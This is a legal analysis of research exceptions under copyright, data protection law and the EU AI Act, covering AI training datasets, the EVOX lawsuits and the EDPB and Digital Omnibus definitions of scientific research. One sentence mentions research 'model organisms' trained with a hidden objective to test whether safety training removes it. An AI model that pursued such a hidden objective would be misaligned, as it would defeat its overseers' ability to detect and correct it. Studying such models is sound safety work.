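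The training step is hard to classify because a university took part. According to EVOX, Stability AI and Runway developed Stable Diffusion with researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. The EU's research exception might cover copies that the university's researchers made, but a company would need the general exception, which does not apply if the rightsholder has opted out. For copies made in the United States, the companies would have to show that the copying was fair use. A court would therefore need to know who downloaded the pictures and where.

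DeviantArt may not have downloaded EVOX's photographs. It sells subscriptions to DreamUp, an image generator built on Stable Diffusion. EVOX alleges that DeviantArt must have copied the photographs, but it also quotes DeviantArt's chief technology officer saying the company did not fine-tune the model. If so, DeviantArt may need no exemption for training. EVOX would then have to show that the model contains copies of its photographs or that DreamUp's pictures infringe its rights.

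PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that the three companies asked the court in October to dismiss the claims. They argue that the training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look". None of these arguments depends on LAION being a research organisation.

### The charge of data laundering

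The technology writer Andy Baio argued in the essay *AI Data Laundering* (2022) that companies avoid accountability and possible legal liability when they leave data collection and model training to universities and nonprofits, some of which they fund. Baio's main example was Make-A-Video, a Meta video generator whose training data included more than ten million Shutterstock clips that University of Oxford researchers had collected. The essay also discussed Stable Diffusion.

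The charge is mostly wrong in Europe as a claim about liability. A mining exception permits only certain people to make certain copies, so a company that later downloads the same picture needs its own legal ground. Rosati says a company that trains a model on a research partner's dataset also needs its own ground, because the company's purpose is different and the public interest that justified the original copying does not extend to it.

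American companies also have to justify their own copying, but some have tried to rely on the nonprofits' purpose. Moreno (2024), in *AI Models' Link To Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question*, reports that AI companies have presented nonprofit datasets as fair use because the nonprofits collect them for academic research and give them away. Meaghan Kent, a copyright lawyer, told Moreno that courts could reach different conclusions about whether commercial use removes that defence, and whether the nonprofit or the company would lose it. Another lawyer, Evan Gourvitz, thought how a company uses the material matters more than whether it paid the nonprofit.

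Gourvitz's view fits the later rulings better, because the judges in the cases against Anthropic and Meta examined what each company had done with the books. A nonprofit's involvement could matter mainly if a company paid for a dataset it planned to use from the start, a possibility the US Copyright Office's remarks leave open. EVOX alleges this about Stability AI and LAION. If EVOX proved it, a judge might treat LAION's copying as part of Stability AI's project, which would weaken the company's position.

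The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that fair use should not depend on where data came from. EFF (2026) warned in a court brief that such a condition would undermine established law. On this view, a company would gain no legal advantage by using a research body's dataset instead of a less respectable source.

A dataset's research origins have not protected its users from lawsuits. Stanford HAI's *Foundation Models and Copyright Questions* cites the Pile, an open collection of text that Meta, Bloomberg and others have used to train models. Several lawsuits have focused on one part of it, Books3, a set of copyrighted e-books from file-sharing networks.

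### Limits on handing over the copies

European law also restricts what a research organisation can do with its copies. Article 3(2) of the 2019 directive requires it to store them with an appropriate level of security and allows it to keep them for scientific research, including to verify results. A university can therefore keep the texts it used to train a model for as long as other scientists may need to check the work, and can probably reuse them in its own later research. In Rosati's view, neither mining exception covers sharing works for training, so the university cannot give the texts to a company as training data.

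Section 60d of the German Copyright Act lets those who pursue non-commercial purposes share texts with a defined group of people for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the research. Access must end when the joint research or the check is finished. A company's scientists might be able to join such a group for a genuine joint study, but this would not let their employer train a product on the texts.

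These limits work well when the copies are hard to obtain. A list of the books a library has scanned is of little use to a company that cannot get the scans. But for pictures on the open web, a list of addresses is almost as useful as the files, because the company can download the pictures itself.

### Stanford's car photographs

American copyright law has no equivalent of Article 3(2), and American researchers have often published the files themselves so others can repeat their experiments. EVOX is suing Stanford University over this practice.

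EVOX Productions' *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that people at Stanford, including at least one from its AI laboratory, gathered pictures from commercial websites such as cars.com, used them to develop a computer program, and then put them online. EVOX says that one set included 11,364 of its images and that it has found copyright registrations for 7,875 of them. A second set, the Stanford Cars Dataset, allegedly included another 225, all registered, and was available on Stanford's website as recently as January 2023.

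EVOX Productions lists nine other websites that later offered the second set. In its suit against Hugging Face, EVOX also says that people have downloaded Hugging Face's copy at least 90,000 times.

The evidence of commercial reuse is weaker. EVOX names Sighthound, a for-profit company that makes software for reading licence plates. Sighthound reported that its model outperformed previously published methods after fine-tuning on the Stanford Cars data. This suggests that Sighthound used the dataset in an experiment, but not that it sold the resulting model. EVOX's photographs also make up less than 3% of the 8,144 pictures in the Hugging Face version of the dataset, so they may have contributed little to the improvement.

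EVOX sued Stanford and three other institutions on 31 December 2024. The claims against the other three failed, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Stanford University sued for copyright infringement* (2026). BYU's *The Race Isn't Over* explains that in July 2025 the judge allowed the claim over Stanford's own copying and distribution to continue. She dismissed the claim that Stanford was responsible for other people's infringement, but let EVOX try again.

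EVOX then argued that Stanford had both materially contributed to other people's infringement and induced it. *The Dataset Debt Comes Due*, an article written by ChatGPT in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, reports that the court rejected the inducement theory in March 2026. The alleged facts suggested that Stanford wanted to support research and reproducibility, not to encourage infringement.

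The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in favour of the internet provider Cox, which focuses on the defendant's intent, has also made liability for other people's copying harder to prove. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* suggests that defendants may still face claims if they receive notice of specific infringing works and do nothing. A university that hosts an old dataset would therefore be unwise to ignore a complaint about it.

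*Was ImageNet offered illegally?* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that Stanford relies on fair use and says it intended the data only for academic research. EVOX's own complaint partly supports this defence, because it alleges that Stanford shared the pictures so that other researchers could check its work. But checking an experiment does not require leaving the data open for anyone to download indefinitely. EVOX points out that Stanford could have protected the files with a password, which would have let it share them with researchers while making commercial reuse harder.

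Stanford also wants to argue that EVOX sued too late, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. American copyright claims usually have a three-year time limit. EVOX says that it discovered the copying in September 2020, and that the two sides agreed to pause the time limit from 31 May 2023, a few months before it would have expired. Briefing on whether the judge can decide the case without a trial is due to start in December 2026.

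A ruling for Stanford would not by itself protect a company that trained a product on the photographs. If Stanford lost only because it had published the files, other universities could switch to publishing links, as LAION did. This would reduce their legal risk but make experiments harder to repeat, because pictures disappear from the web and later researchers would not have the same data.

### What companies can still use

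A list of links can contain much of the value of the research that produced it. EVOX Productions counted at least 103,957 of its photographs linked in LAION-2B-en, the English-language part of LAION's dataset. LAION also estimated how likely each picture was to contain a watermark, and EVOX argues that the companies could have used these scores to avoid watermarked pictures. Either way, the companies received the results of LAION's sorting without doing it themselves.

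A European opt-out can still stop a company from using LAION's links to download pictures. The company makes its own copies, so an opt-out in place when it downloads a picture should count even if there was none when LAION visited the page. An opt-out added after the download comes too late to stop that copy.

Trained model weights are harder to control. EVOX cites research in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got an early version of Stable Diffusion to produce almost identical copies of some training images. EVOX also quotes Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, as saying that Stable Diffusion compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. This cannot be literally true of every image, because LAION-2B-en has two billion images, which would leave about one byte of the file for each.

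Courts have disagreed about whether AI models contain copies of the works used to train them. The English court in *Getty Images v Stability AI* did not treat Stable Diffusion as an infringing copy, but the Munich court that ruled for GEMA found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. If a model contains no copies of the works, a company can usually use it without relying on any mining exception. If the model does contain copies, even the university that trained it may be unable to release it lawfully.

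Know-how moves most freely from research into products, since copyright does not protect methods. Patrick Esser, who co-invented the method behind Stable Diffusion, was a scientist at Runway when the model came out, so Runway could use his expertise in its own products.

### Libraries that release language models

National libraries and universities have good reasons to train language models. They hold large digitised collections, and companies may not find it profitable to build a good model for a language with few speakers. The national libraries of Norway and Sweden have both released language models. Public research bodies also have a mission to share their results, and the EU's research funding programmes generally require open publication.

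If a library has lawful access to a collection and trains a model on it for scientific research, it can rely on Article 3 even for books whose publishers have opted out. Planning to release the model should not by itself rule out the exception, because publishing results is part of scientific research. If the model contains no protected parts of the books, the library has a good case that it can release the model to everyone, including companies.

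The charge of data laundering is strongest here. Suppose that a national law library trains a model on legal commentaries, including some whose publishers have opted out, and releases the weights. A software company could then use the model to build a paid research service for lawyers. The company would have needed a licence to copy the opted-out commentaries itself, but it can benefit from the library's copying without making new copies. It therefore gets much of the value of the research exemption, even though the exemption does not pass to it.

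The company would still need a licence or the general exception to copy works for further training, including the library's original texts. Commentaries with opt-outs would therefore remain unavailable without a licence, so the company might be unable to correct weaknesses in the model by going back to the texts it was trained on.

The library has to consider other rights besides authors' copyright. EU law gives press publishers two years of protection against online use of their publications by internet services, and it protects the investment in a database for fifteen years. The library could reduce some of the risk by leaving out recent newspapers, although the newspaper archive might still have database protection. Public bodies are less free to use their own database rights to stop others from reusing their data.

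Publishers could also argue that the release fails the three-step test because lawyers would use the free model instead of buying the commentaries. This harm is easier to imagine than the harm from LAION's comparison of pictures with captions. The harm would depend on how well the model replaces the books, so a library should test for memorised passages and for answers that closely follow a single work before release.

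Even so, an open release by a library is much easier to defend than a private arrangement with a company. The library's scientists choose the project, other researchers can study the result, and every company gets it on the same day. The defence is weaker if a company suggests the project and supplies the computers because it wants a model trained on works whose rightsholders have opted out. The EU's test of decisive influence might not rule this out.

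### How much companies gain

Lower costs are the most dependable advantage of using a research body's data. LAION gave away a dataset that a company would otherwise have had to build, but competitors can download it too. Tinglong Dai, a business professor at Johns Hopkins University, told Moreno that nonprofit datasets were crucial in the short term but would lose value in the long run, because it is hard to beat competitors who use the same data.

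Public datasets can also make it easier to sue companies, as Keller implied in defending LAION. EVOX found its pictures by searching LAION's list. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that claims against NVIDIA survived an early challenge because the authors had adequately alleged that a model was trained on a dataset containing their works. A company can more easily hide what it copied if it collects the data itself and keeps the list secret.

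Companies may gain time when rightholders sue the research body first. Kneschke's case against LAION has reached Germany's highest civil court without a ruling on Stability AI's training. However, rightholders can also sue the companies directly, as artists did in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (N.D. Cal. 2024). The judge allowed part of that case to continue even though LAION was not a defendant.

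The connection with universities may also make AI training look more respectable. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, by the law professor Edward Lee, traces the use of very large datasets to university researchers and recommends that courts consider this history. The history helps explain why people train models on so many works, and it may support the claim that training has a purpose of its own. But it has little bearing on market harm, because a company can use a university's method to build a product that competes with the works the company copied.

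## Scientific research in data protection law

A dataset that copyright law allows a lab to use may still contain information about people. Faces appear in many of the pictures LAION linked to, and chatbot companies store conversations in which users describe their illnesses, debts and marriages. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of such information by companies, universities and charities. The UK has its own version, the UK GDPR.

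Both versions favour scientific research in several ways, and neither requires researchers to belong to a non-profit organisation or have a non-commercial purpose. A company's research division is therefore much more likely to benefit than under the EU's research exception to copyright. The division must still show that its work is scientific research, and regulators and lawmakers disagree about what qualifies.

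### What researchers gain

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract with that person, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. It must also specify its purposes when it collects the data, and it cannot later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Several rules are looser for research:

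| | Usual rule | Rule for scientific research |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse for a new purpose | The new purpose must be compatible with the original one | Research counts as compatible |
| Storage | Only as long as the original purpose requires | Longer, if the data is kept only for research |
| Informing people whose data came from another source | Required, with a few exceptions | Not required if it would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research |
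| Requests for erasure | The organisation must often comply | It can refuse if erasure would seriously impair the research |
| Objections | The organisation must usually stop | It can refuse if the research is necessary for a public-interest task |

Reuse is the most valuable of these to an AI lab, because the lab may already hold years of data collected for other purposes. The European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national regulators, says that an organisation does not have to test whether a research purpose is compatible with the original one (EDPB, 2026). But it must ensure that its original legal ground also suits the research. If users let a company store their chats only for rereading, that consent would probably not cover training a model.

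The limits on people's rights help companies less. A company that chooses its own research topics rarely has a public-interest task, so it will usually have to respect objections. Deleting one user's chats from a collection of millions is also unlikely to seriously impair a study. The company has a stronger argument against deletion after training, when removing the user's influence might require retraining the model.

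The exception to the duty to inform people covers data a lab gets from sources other than those people, such as web pages. But a lab that wants to reuse conversations it collected from its own users must first tell them about the new purpose.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions. An organisation that relies on research as its reason for using such data also needs a basis in EU or national law.

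In return for these advantages, Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards. Researchers must use no more personal data than they need, and must work with data that does not identify people if the research allows it. The EDPB also recommends safeguards such as independent ethical oversight, secure computing environments and confidentiality agreements. Article 89 also lets member states restrict further rights, such as the right of access, so a lab with users in several countries may face different rules in each. *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2026), from the privacy think tank CIPL, criticises "persistent fragmentation in national interpretation".

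When a university and a company work on the same data, they have to establish and document who is responsible for what. As in copyright law, the university's research purpose does not cover the company's own product work.

### Commercial research in the GDPR and UK law

Under Recital 159 of the GDPR, scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include, for example, technological development, applied research and privately funded research. This clearly covers research funded by companies, but "privately funded" does not mean quite the same as "commercial". Recitals also only guide the interpretation of the law and are not rules themselves.

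UK law now states explicitly that scientific research can be commercial. Section 67 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, defines scientific research as "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether it is publicly or privately funded and whether it is carried out "as a commercial or non-commercial activity". The definition includes technological development and demonstration, so far as they can reasonably be described as scientific. Only public health studies must also be in the public interest.

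In British data protection law, a company that trains a model for sale may be doing scientific research under section 67, but it cannot use the copyright exception for text and data mining, which requires a solely non-commercial research purpose.

Section 67 does not define "scientific", nor does it require researchers to publish their results or work independently of the sales department. A company that tests a hypothesis by a sound method and keeps the results secret could qualify. This makes the section easy for companies to use, but weakens the argument that research deserves special treatment because other people learn from it.

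The UK limits the reuse of data that an organisation collected with people's consent. The government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* list four situations in which an organisation may use such data for a new purpose, and scientific research is not one of them. The usual solution is to ask for consent again. The Act also allows people to consent to an area of research before the researchers know exactly what they will study, subject to conditions.

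Moving data to a separate research company does not avoid these limits. According to the notes, the company that hands over the data may be reusing it, although the company receiving it is not, since it has not held the data before. A chatbot business would therefore have to justify giving conversations to its research subsidiary.

### The draft guidelines of April 2026

EU regulators have proposed a more demanding test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for public consultation, set out six factors for deciding whether a project is scientific research:

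1. A methodical and systematic approach.
2. Adherence to ethical standards.
3. Verifiability and transparency.
4. Autonomy and independence.
5. The objectives of the research.
6. The potential to contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways.

A project that meets all six factors can be presumed to be scientific research. A project that misses any of them can still qualify, but the organisation must be able to show why it should.

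The guidelines cover commercial research and research that relies on AI, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026). But a law-firm analysis on LexBlog (2026) suggests that the six factors narrow what counts as scientific research. According to the EDPB's factsheet on the guidelines, *Scientific research* (2026), the GDPR's research provisions apply only to activities that are "genuinely scientific".

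AI companies should easily satisfy some factors, because their engineers work methodically, run controlled comparisons and often apply known techniques in new ways. Verifiability is harder to satisfy for a company that publishes a model's test scores but not the code or data behind them. Such a company might instead let outside scientists check the results under a confidentiality agreement.

Autonomy and independence is likely to be the hardest factor to apply to company research. A research division can choose its own questions and publish unwelcome results, but its parent company sets its budget and can usually block publication. If independence meant having no owner with a commercial interest, almost no company research would meet the factor, which would be hard to reconcile with recital 159. A more workable test would be whether the scientists could have reached and reported a result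 that hurt sales.

Using an AI tool to study a disease is easier to classify as scientific research than building a general-purpose model. In a response to the consultation, Manab (2026) objected that the draft does not address whether training a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, is scientific research. The draft cites the AI Act only once, in a footnote about the general concept of research.

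Manab also objected that the draft does not provide for reassessing a project's research status. Manab is concerned that a project can keep its research label after the facts that justified it have changed, and gives the example of OpenAI, whose founding documents changed between 2018 and 2026. This is a serious gap for hybrid labs, because a model can begin as an experiment and become a product without anyone collecting new data. The GDPR already requires an organisation to justify each purpose, so a regulator could challenge the later use. But a duty to review the label at set points, such as before a release, would make the change harder to overlook.

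Companies criticized the draft from the opposite side. Meta called for substantial revision and questioned whether parts of it exceeded the EDPB's powers. Google's *Response to the EDPB’s draft Guidelines 1/2026* (2026) asked for practical certainty, particularly for developing and demonstrating AI.

Universities also had doubts, mainly about timing. The Guild (2026), a network of research universities, pointed out that the EDPB had not considered the definition of research that EU lawmakers were already negotiating. Privacy Next's *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 1/2026 on Processing of Personal Data* called the timing unusual. If lawmakers adopt a different test, the EDPB will have to rewrite its guidelines.

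The consultation closed on 25 June 2026, and the EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version since. A final version would not bind the courts, but national regulators would probably follow it.

### The Digital Omnibus

The definition under negotiation is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025. William Fry's *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) explains that the Commission's research-related changes to the GDPR are meant to reduce barriers to innovation.

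Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, quotes the proposed definition, which would become Article 4(38) of the GDPR. Scientific research would mean "any research which can also support innovation", such as technological development and demonstration. The work would have to:

- contribute to existing scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways;
- aim to contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing; and
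- follow the ethical standards of its field.

Researchers could pursue a commercial interest as well.

Almost any new AI product applies existing knowledge in a novel way. The aim of contributing to society's general knowledge is more restrictive, since a company that keeps its findings secret adds little to that knowledge. But the Commission's wording requires the aim, not publication, so a company could say it hoped to publish later.

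The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in a joint opinion on 11 February 2026. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that they supported a single definition but asked lawmakers to make it more precise by clarifying that research should follow a systematic method, be independent, and lead to transparent and verifiable results. The EDPB included all these elements in its draft guidelines two months later.

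The proposal also divided other groups. The *Opening statement on the Digital Omnibus package* from FuJo, a media research institute in Dublin, warns that the proposal blurs the boundary between commercial activity and research that clearly serves the public. EARE wants a definition that reflects how innovation works today, and notes that the package contains a different definition of scientific research for the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data. A hybrid lab's work could therefore count as research under one law but not the other. The *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* from Science Europe, which represents research funders and institutes, argues that the definition should depend on method rather than on expected innovation. A study that only repeats an earlier experiment would then clearly count.

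The two members of the European Parliament leading the work have proposed opposing definitions. Wyber reports that Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, follows the OECD's template for research and development. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would remove the sentence on commercial interests and cover only autonomous research in the public interest.

Other members have proposed amendments specifically about AI. Kluwer Copyright Blog describes one from the liberal Renew group that would allow developing, training and testing AI models to count as research if the work met the general conditions. Some centre-right members would count AI development as research only until the system goes on the market, while members on the far left and far right would exclude it altogether. A social democratic amendment would require research to be "functionally separated" from making money, tracking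 and profiling.

Wyber argues that excluding AI development would conflict with the Commission's efforts to attract AI researchers to Europe. But a government can welcome researchers and still expect them to follow the ordinary rules on personal data. Even so, excluding all AI development would go too far, because the exclusion would cover a university's study of why small models make mistakes as well as a company's next chatbot.

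National governments have been more cautious than the Commission. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the Commission's definition from an early compromise between the governments. A recital in a later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists considerations such as method, ethics, transparency and independence. Under this draft, companies could do research in industry settings, and anyone could use the results commercially. Transparency might involve publishing the results, with exceptions for trade secrets.

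In a joint statement published by the software trade association BSA, industry groups objected that the governments' compromise texts significantly weakened the plan to simplify the law.

Governments had expected to agree on their position in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). They agreed on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, explains that negotiations between the institutions can begin once Parliament has its own position. On 27 November, Science Europe still described these negotiations as upcoming. EU leaders wanted a deal by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. Until there is a deal, the GDPR still has no definition of scientific research.

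The result could also affect copyright law. The Commission is consulting on a harmonised copyright exception for research, and Wyber expects that exception to need a definition too.

### A lab that trains on its users' conversations

Suppose a company stores users' conversations with its chatbot to provide the service. Its research team selects conversations in which users corrected the chatbot and trains a model on them to test whether it gets better at admitting mistakes. The team publishes a paper, and the company sells the same model as the next version of its chatbot.

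Under the UK test, the training can probably count as scientific research because the team had a question and a method for answering it. The company's plan to sell the model does not disqualify it. Adding last month's conversations to a routine update would be technological development, but it would be hard to describe as scientific.

The company's right to reuse the conversations for research depends on its legal ground for storing them. If it relied on consent, it cannot reuse them just because the new purpose is research. If it relied on its contract with users, the research counts as compatible with the original purpose, as long as the company applies the required safeguards. The company also needs a legal ground for the training itself, most likely a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against its users' privacy.

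Sensitive information weakens the company's position. Some users will have discussed their health or sex lives, and the UK's research condition for using such data requires the research to be in the public interest. The public may well benefit from a model that admits its mistakes, but not from one that keeps customers chatting for longer. The company could try to filter out sensitive conversations, though it would probably miss some.

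Under the EDPB's draft, the same project has a mixed record:

| Factor | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Method | Strong, if the team set out its question and tests in advance |
| Ethics | Depends on whether anyone independent reviewed the use of private conversations |
| Verifiability | Weak, unless outsiders can check the results without seeing users' private data |
| Independence | Weak, if product managers chose the topic or could block the paper |
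| Objectives | Mixed, because the company wanted both an answer and a product |
| Contribution | Strong, if the paper reports something new or a new use of a known method |

The company probably would not benefit from the presumption and would have to justify its claim. It could improve its position by letting the team publish whatever it found and by giving outside scientists supervised access to test the model. It could not make its findings verifiable by publishing the conversations, because that would expose the people the GDPR protects.

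Selling the model is a separate activity from the study. Answering customers' questions is not research under either test, even if training the model was. If the model has memorised personal data that users can extract, the company needs a legal ground to keep using that data in a commercial service. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR no longer restricts the model itself, although it still applies to new conversations with customers. The company would then keep the commercial benefit of data it had reused as a researcher, much as a software company can benefit from a library's model under copyright law.

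Separating the two projects would be more defensible. The research team could train an experimental model on conversations with names and other identifying details removed, publish its findings, and never release the model. The product team could then apply the published method in a separate training run, relying on a legitimate interest and letting users opt out. Under the governments' June draft, AI development may serve a legitimate interest, so the product team would not need to call its work research.

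The Digital Omnibus could change the result for the original, combined project. The Commission's definition would allow the company's commercial aim, but Kaljurand's would probably exclude the project. Under the amendments that end research status at market entry, the training could count as research until the company released the model. The company would find the amendment on functional separation hardest to satisfy, because a single training run produced both the paper's results and the product.

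## The research exclusions in the EU AI Act

Even if a lab has trained a model lawfully, the EU AI Act may regulate what it does next. The Act's main duties fall on providers, meaning those who develop an AI system or model and place it on the market or put it into service. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that diagnoses patients or selects job applicants, must manage risks, document their data and keep technical records. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have separate duties. The Act also bans a few practices, including social scoring.

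Two exclusions free research from these rules. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the 2024 wording of both.

| | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|
| What it excludes | Systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development | Any research, testing or development activity on a system or model |
| Product development | Not covered | Covered |
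| When it ends | When someone uses the system for anything else | When someone places the system on the market or puts it into service |
| Testing in real-world conditions | Not mentioned | Not covered |

Neither exclusion depends on the type of organisation or mentions a non-commercial purpose. *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) criticises both for relying on an outdated distinction between commercial and non-commercial research. That criticism fits copyright law better than the AI Act, which mainly separates studying a system from using it. A hospital that builds a free diagnostic tool for its own patients has no commercial aim, but the Act covers the tool because a wrong diagnosis is equally harmful whoever made the software.

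### The wording of Article 2(6)

Article 2(6) excludes an AI system only if its developers made it specifically for science. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) gives the example of a university that buys a company's lung cancer software and uses it only for research. The exclusion does not apply, because the company developed the software to diagnose patients. Recital 25 supports this, since it keeps AI systems that were not made specifically for science subject to the Act even when researchers use them in their work (AI Act Explorer).

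The developers must also have put the system into service for science. Meszaros and colleagues find the rule unclear when only this second condition holds, as when a team starts building a tool to detect melanoma in patients but finishes it purely for research. Read literally, the exclusion does not apply, but they think that result would be illogical. A sensible answer is to judge the tool by the purpose of the version the team finished.

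Recital 109 describes a broader exemption for general-purpose models, under which people who "develop or use" them for scientific research should not have to comply with the duties of model providers. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research points out that this conflicts with Article 2(6), whose exemption requires both development and use for science, and that a recital cannot override an article. The conflict has little practical effect on scientists who only use someone else's model, because they are not its providers.

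Article 2(6) refers to putting a system into service but not to placing it on the market. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, conclude that the exclusion covers use within a research institution and direct supply to a collaborator, but perhaps not publication. Meszaros and colleagues assume that it also covers a system placed on the market solely for research. The wording supports Wernick and Meding's reading, because Article 2(8) mentions both steps and Article 2(6) only one. Their reading has an odd result, though, because a scientist can send a model to a colleague and keep the exclusion but may lose it by posting the model publicly.

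The word "sole" rules out mixed purposes, as it does in the British copyright exception, so a model used for both a paper and a product does not qualify.

### Scientific and product-oriented research

Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means work related to developing a product or further developing a substance, such as scaling up production in a pilot plant.

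Pistillo derives two criteria from this, scale and purpose, and suggests how they might apply to AI. Scientific research could include training "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as a hidden objective, to study how it arises or whether safety training removes it. It could also include building models for interpretability research, the study of how a network computes its answers. Pistillo's examples of product-oriented research are training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems and ways to use computer chips more efficiently.

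Scale is a weaker criterion than purpose, because a one-tonne limit has no obvious equivalent in AI and, as Pistillo acknowledges, the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. Purpose is more relevant but harder to apply, because a general finding about how models learn may end up in the next product. If that possibility were enough to make research product-oriented, almost no AI research would qualify for the exclusion. A more workable test would be whether the developers made a particular model to answer a question or to become, or directly improve, a product.

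A company's research division can meet this test for some of its projects. Wernick and Meding note that commentators have accepted that work by units such as Google Health could fall under the scientific exclusion in some circumstances. Meszaros and colleagues agree that the test is whether the activity is exclusively scientific, although they think public bodies may find this easier to show because their research is often more open. A model organism that a company's scientists train, study and never use for anything else should qualify, but the company's main language model should not, even if the same scientists publish papers about it.

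The university lab with a company partner has a similar problem. Some public funders require such partnerships, and many expect researchers to pass their findings to industry. Joint projects need not be product-oriented, but if the company joins because it wants to sell the resulting system, it is hard to claim that the system's "sole purpose" is research. The lab must then rely on Article 2(8), which allows commercial aims until the system leaves development.

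### Testing outside the laboratory

The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers "any" research, testing or development activity before a system is placed on the market or put into service. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) gives as examples planning, the initial training of a model and its later refinement. Pistillo's full memorandum leaves open whether all three qualify, but the word "any" suggests that they do.

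The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Developers can test a high-risk system this way if they meet the Act's conditions, which include a testing plan and participants' consent. They can also use a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for trying out new systems.

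Meszaros and colleagues describe four hypothetical ways in which a developer of medical AI might try to avoid these rules:

- It collects data in Belgium, then hires a company in India to test the model on patients there.
- It tests the model in what it calls a simulation, but keeps feeding live data into it.
- It splits a diagnostic platform into three systems and submits one for real-world testing. The other two officially stay in the laboratory but benefit from the live data.
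- It places a device in a hospital room that silently records doctors and patients. The model makes its predictions in the developer's laboratory, and nobody at the hospital sees them.

They think such schemes are unlikely to succeed because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU, wherever the provider is. The Indian trial is a harder case because the patients are outside the EU. A regulator might have to argue that the developer uses the system's output in Belgium when it studies the results.

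A diagnostic system running in silent mode is also hard to classify because nobody acts on its predictions. Meszaros and colleagues think that running the system this way may still count as testing it for its intended purpose. If the developer checks only the hardware or the data connection, the work may remain in the development phase.

A chatbot company could similarly run an unreleased model on customers' live questions and show the answers only to its engineers. This might also count as real-world testing, but the Act's detailed rules on such tests concern high-risk systems, so the consequences for an ordinary chatbot would be small.

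### When a use outside research comes later

Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a model that began purely as research would lose the exclusion retroactively if it turned out to be commercially valuable, or would be permanently banned from use outside research. A permanent ban is unlikely, because Recital 25 allows for systems that reach the market "as a result of" research and requires their providers to comply with the Act when that happens.

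The developers' earlier purpose should determine whether the exclusion has ended or never applied. Suppose a team builds a model to study how networks store facts, and after a year of research a product manager discovers that it is good at searching archives. The year of research should remain excluded, and the Act should apply from the model's first use as an archive tool. If the company had wanted an archive tool all along, science was never the sole purpose, and Article 2(6) never applied.

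This difference matters little for the development work, which Article 2(8) covers in either case. It matters more for the year when the team was already using the finished model, because Article 2(6) may have been the company's only protection then.

The original purpose can be hard to prove, as in British copyright law. Meszaros and colleagues add that researchers may not know whether their work will have practical applications. A dated research plan would help establish the purpose, as would a record of who used the model and for what.

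The same rules apply to projects that nobody intends to sell. Meszaros and colleagues worry that researchers who give governments or charities free models for predicting disease or responding to disasters could face the full requirements of the Act, and that companies might then take over this work. The cost of compliance is a problem for a small team, but it is a better argument for financial and technical help than for an exclusion, because a faulty forecast is just as dangerous to an emergency service when the model is free.

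### When a lab uses its own model

Labs often use a model in their own work before they release it. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did. California's law on advanced models explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from this internal deployment, but the EU AI Act does not mention it.

Pistillo argues that internal deployment normally brings a system under the Act, mainly because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union" for its intended purpose. If a lab gives its engineers in Paris a coding assistant, it has supplied the assistant for its own use in the EU.

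Pistillo also finds support in three other parts of Article 2. The Act covers deployers (organisations that use AI systems under their own authority) in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the EU, for instance when an American lab sends its AI's research results to staff in Europe. "Placing on the market" might also include internal business use, since supply can be free of charge. Pistillo admits that this last reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, and it would leave little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

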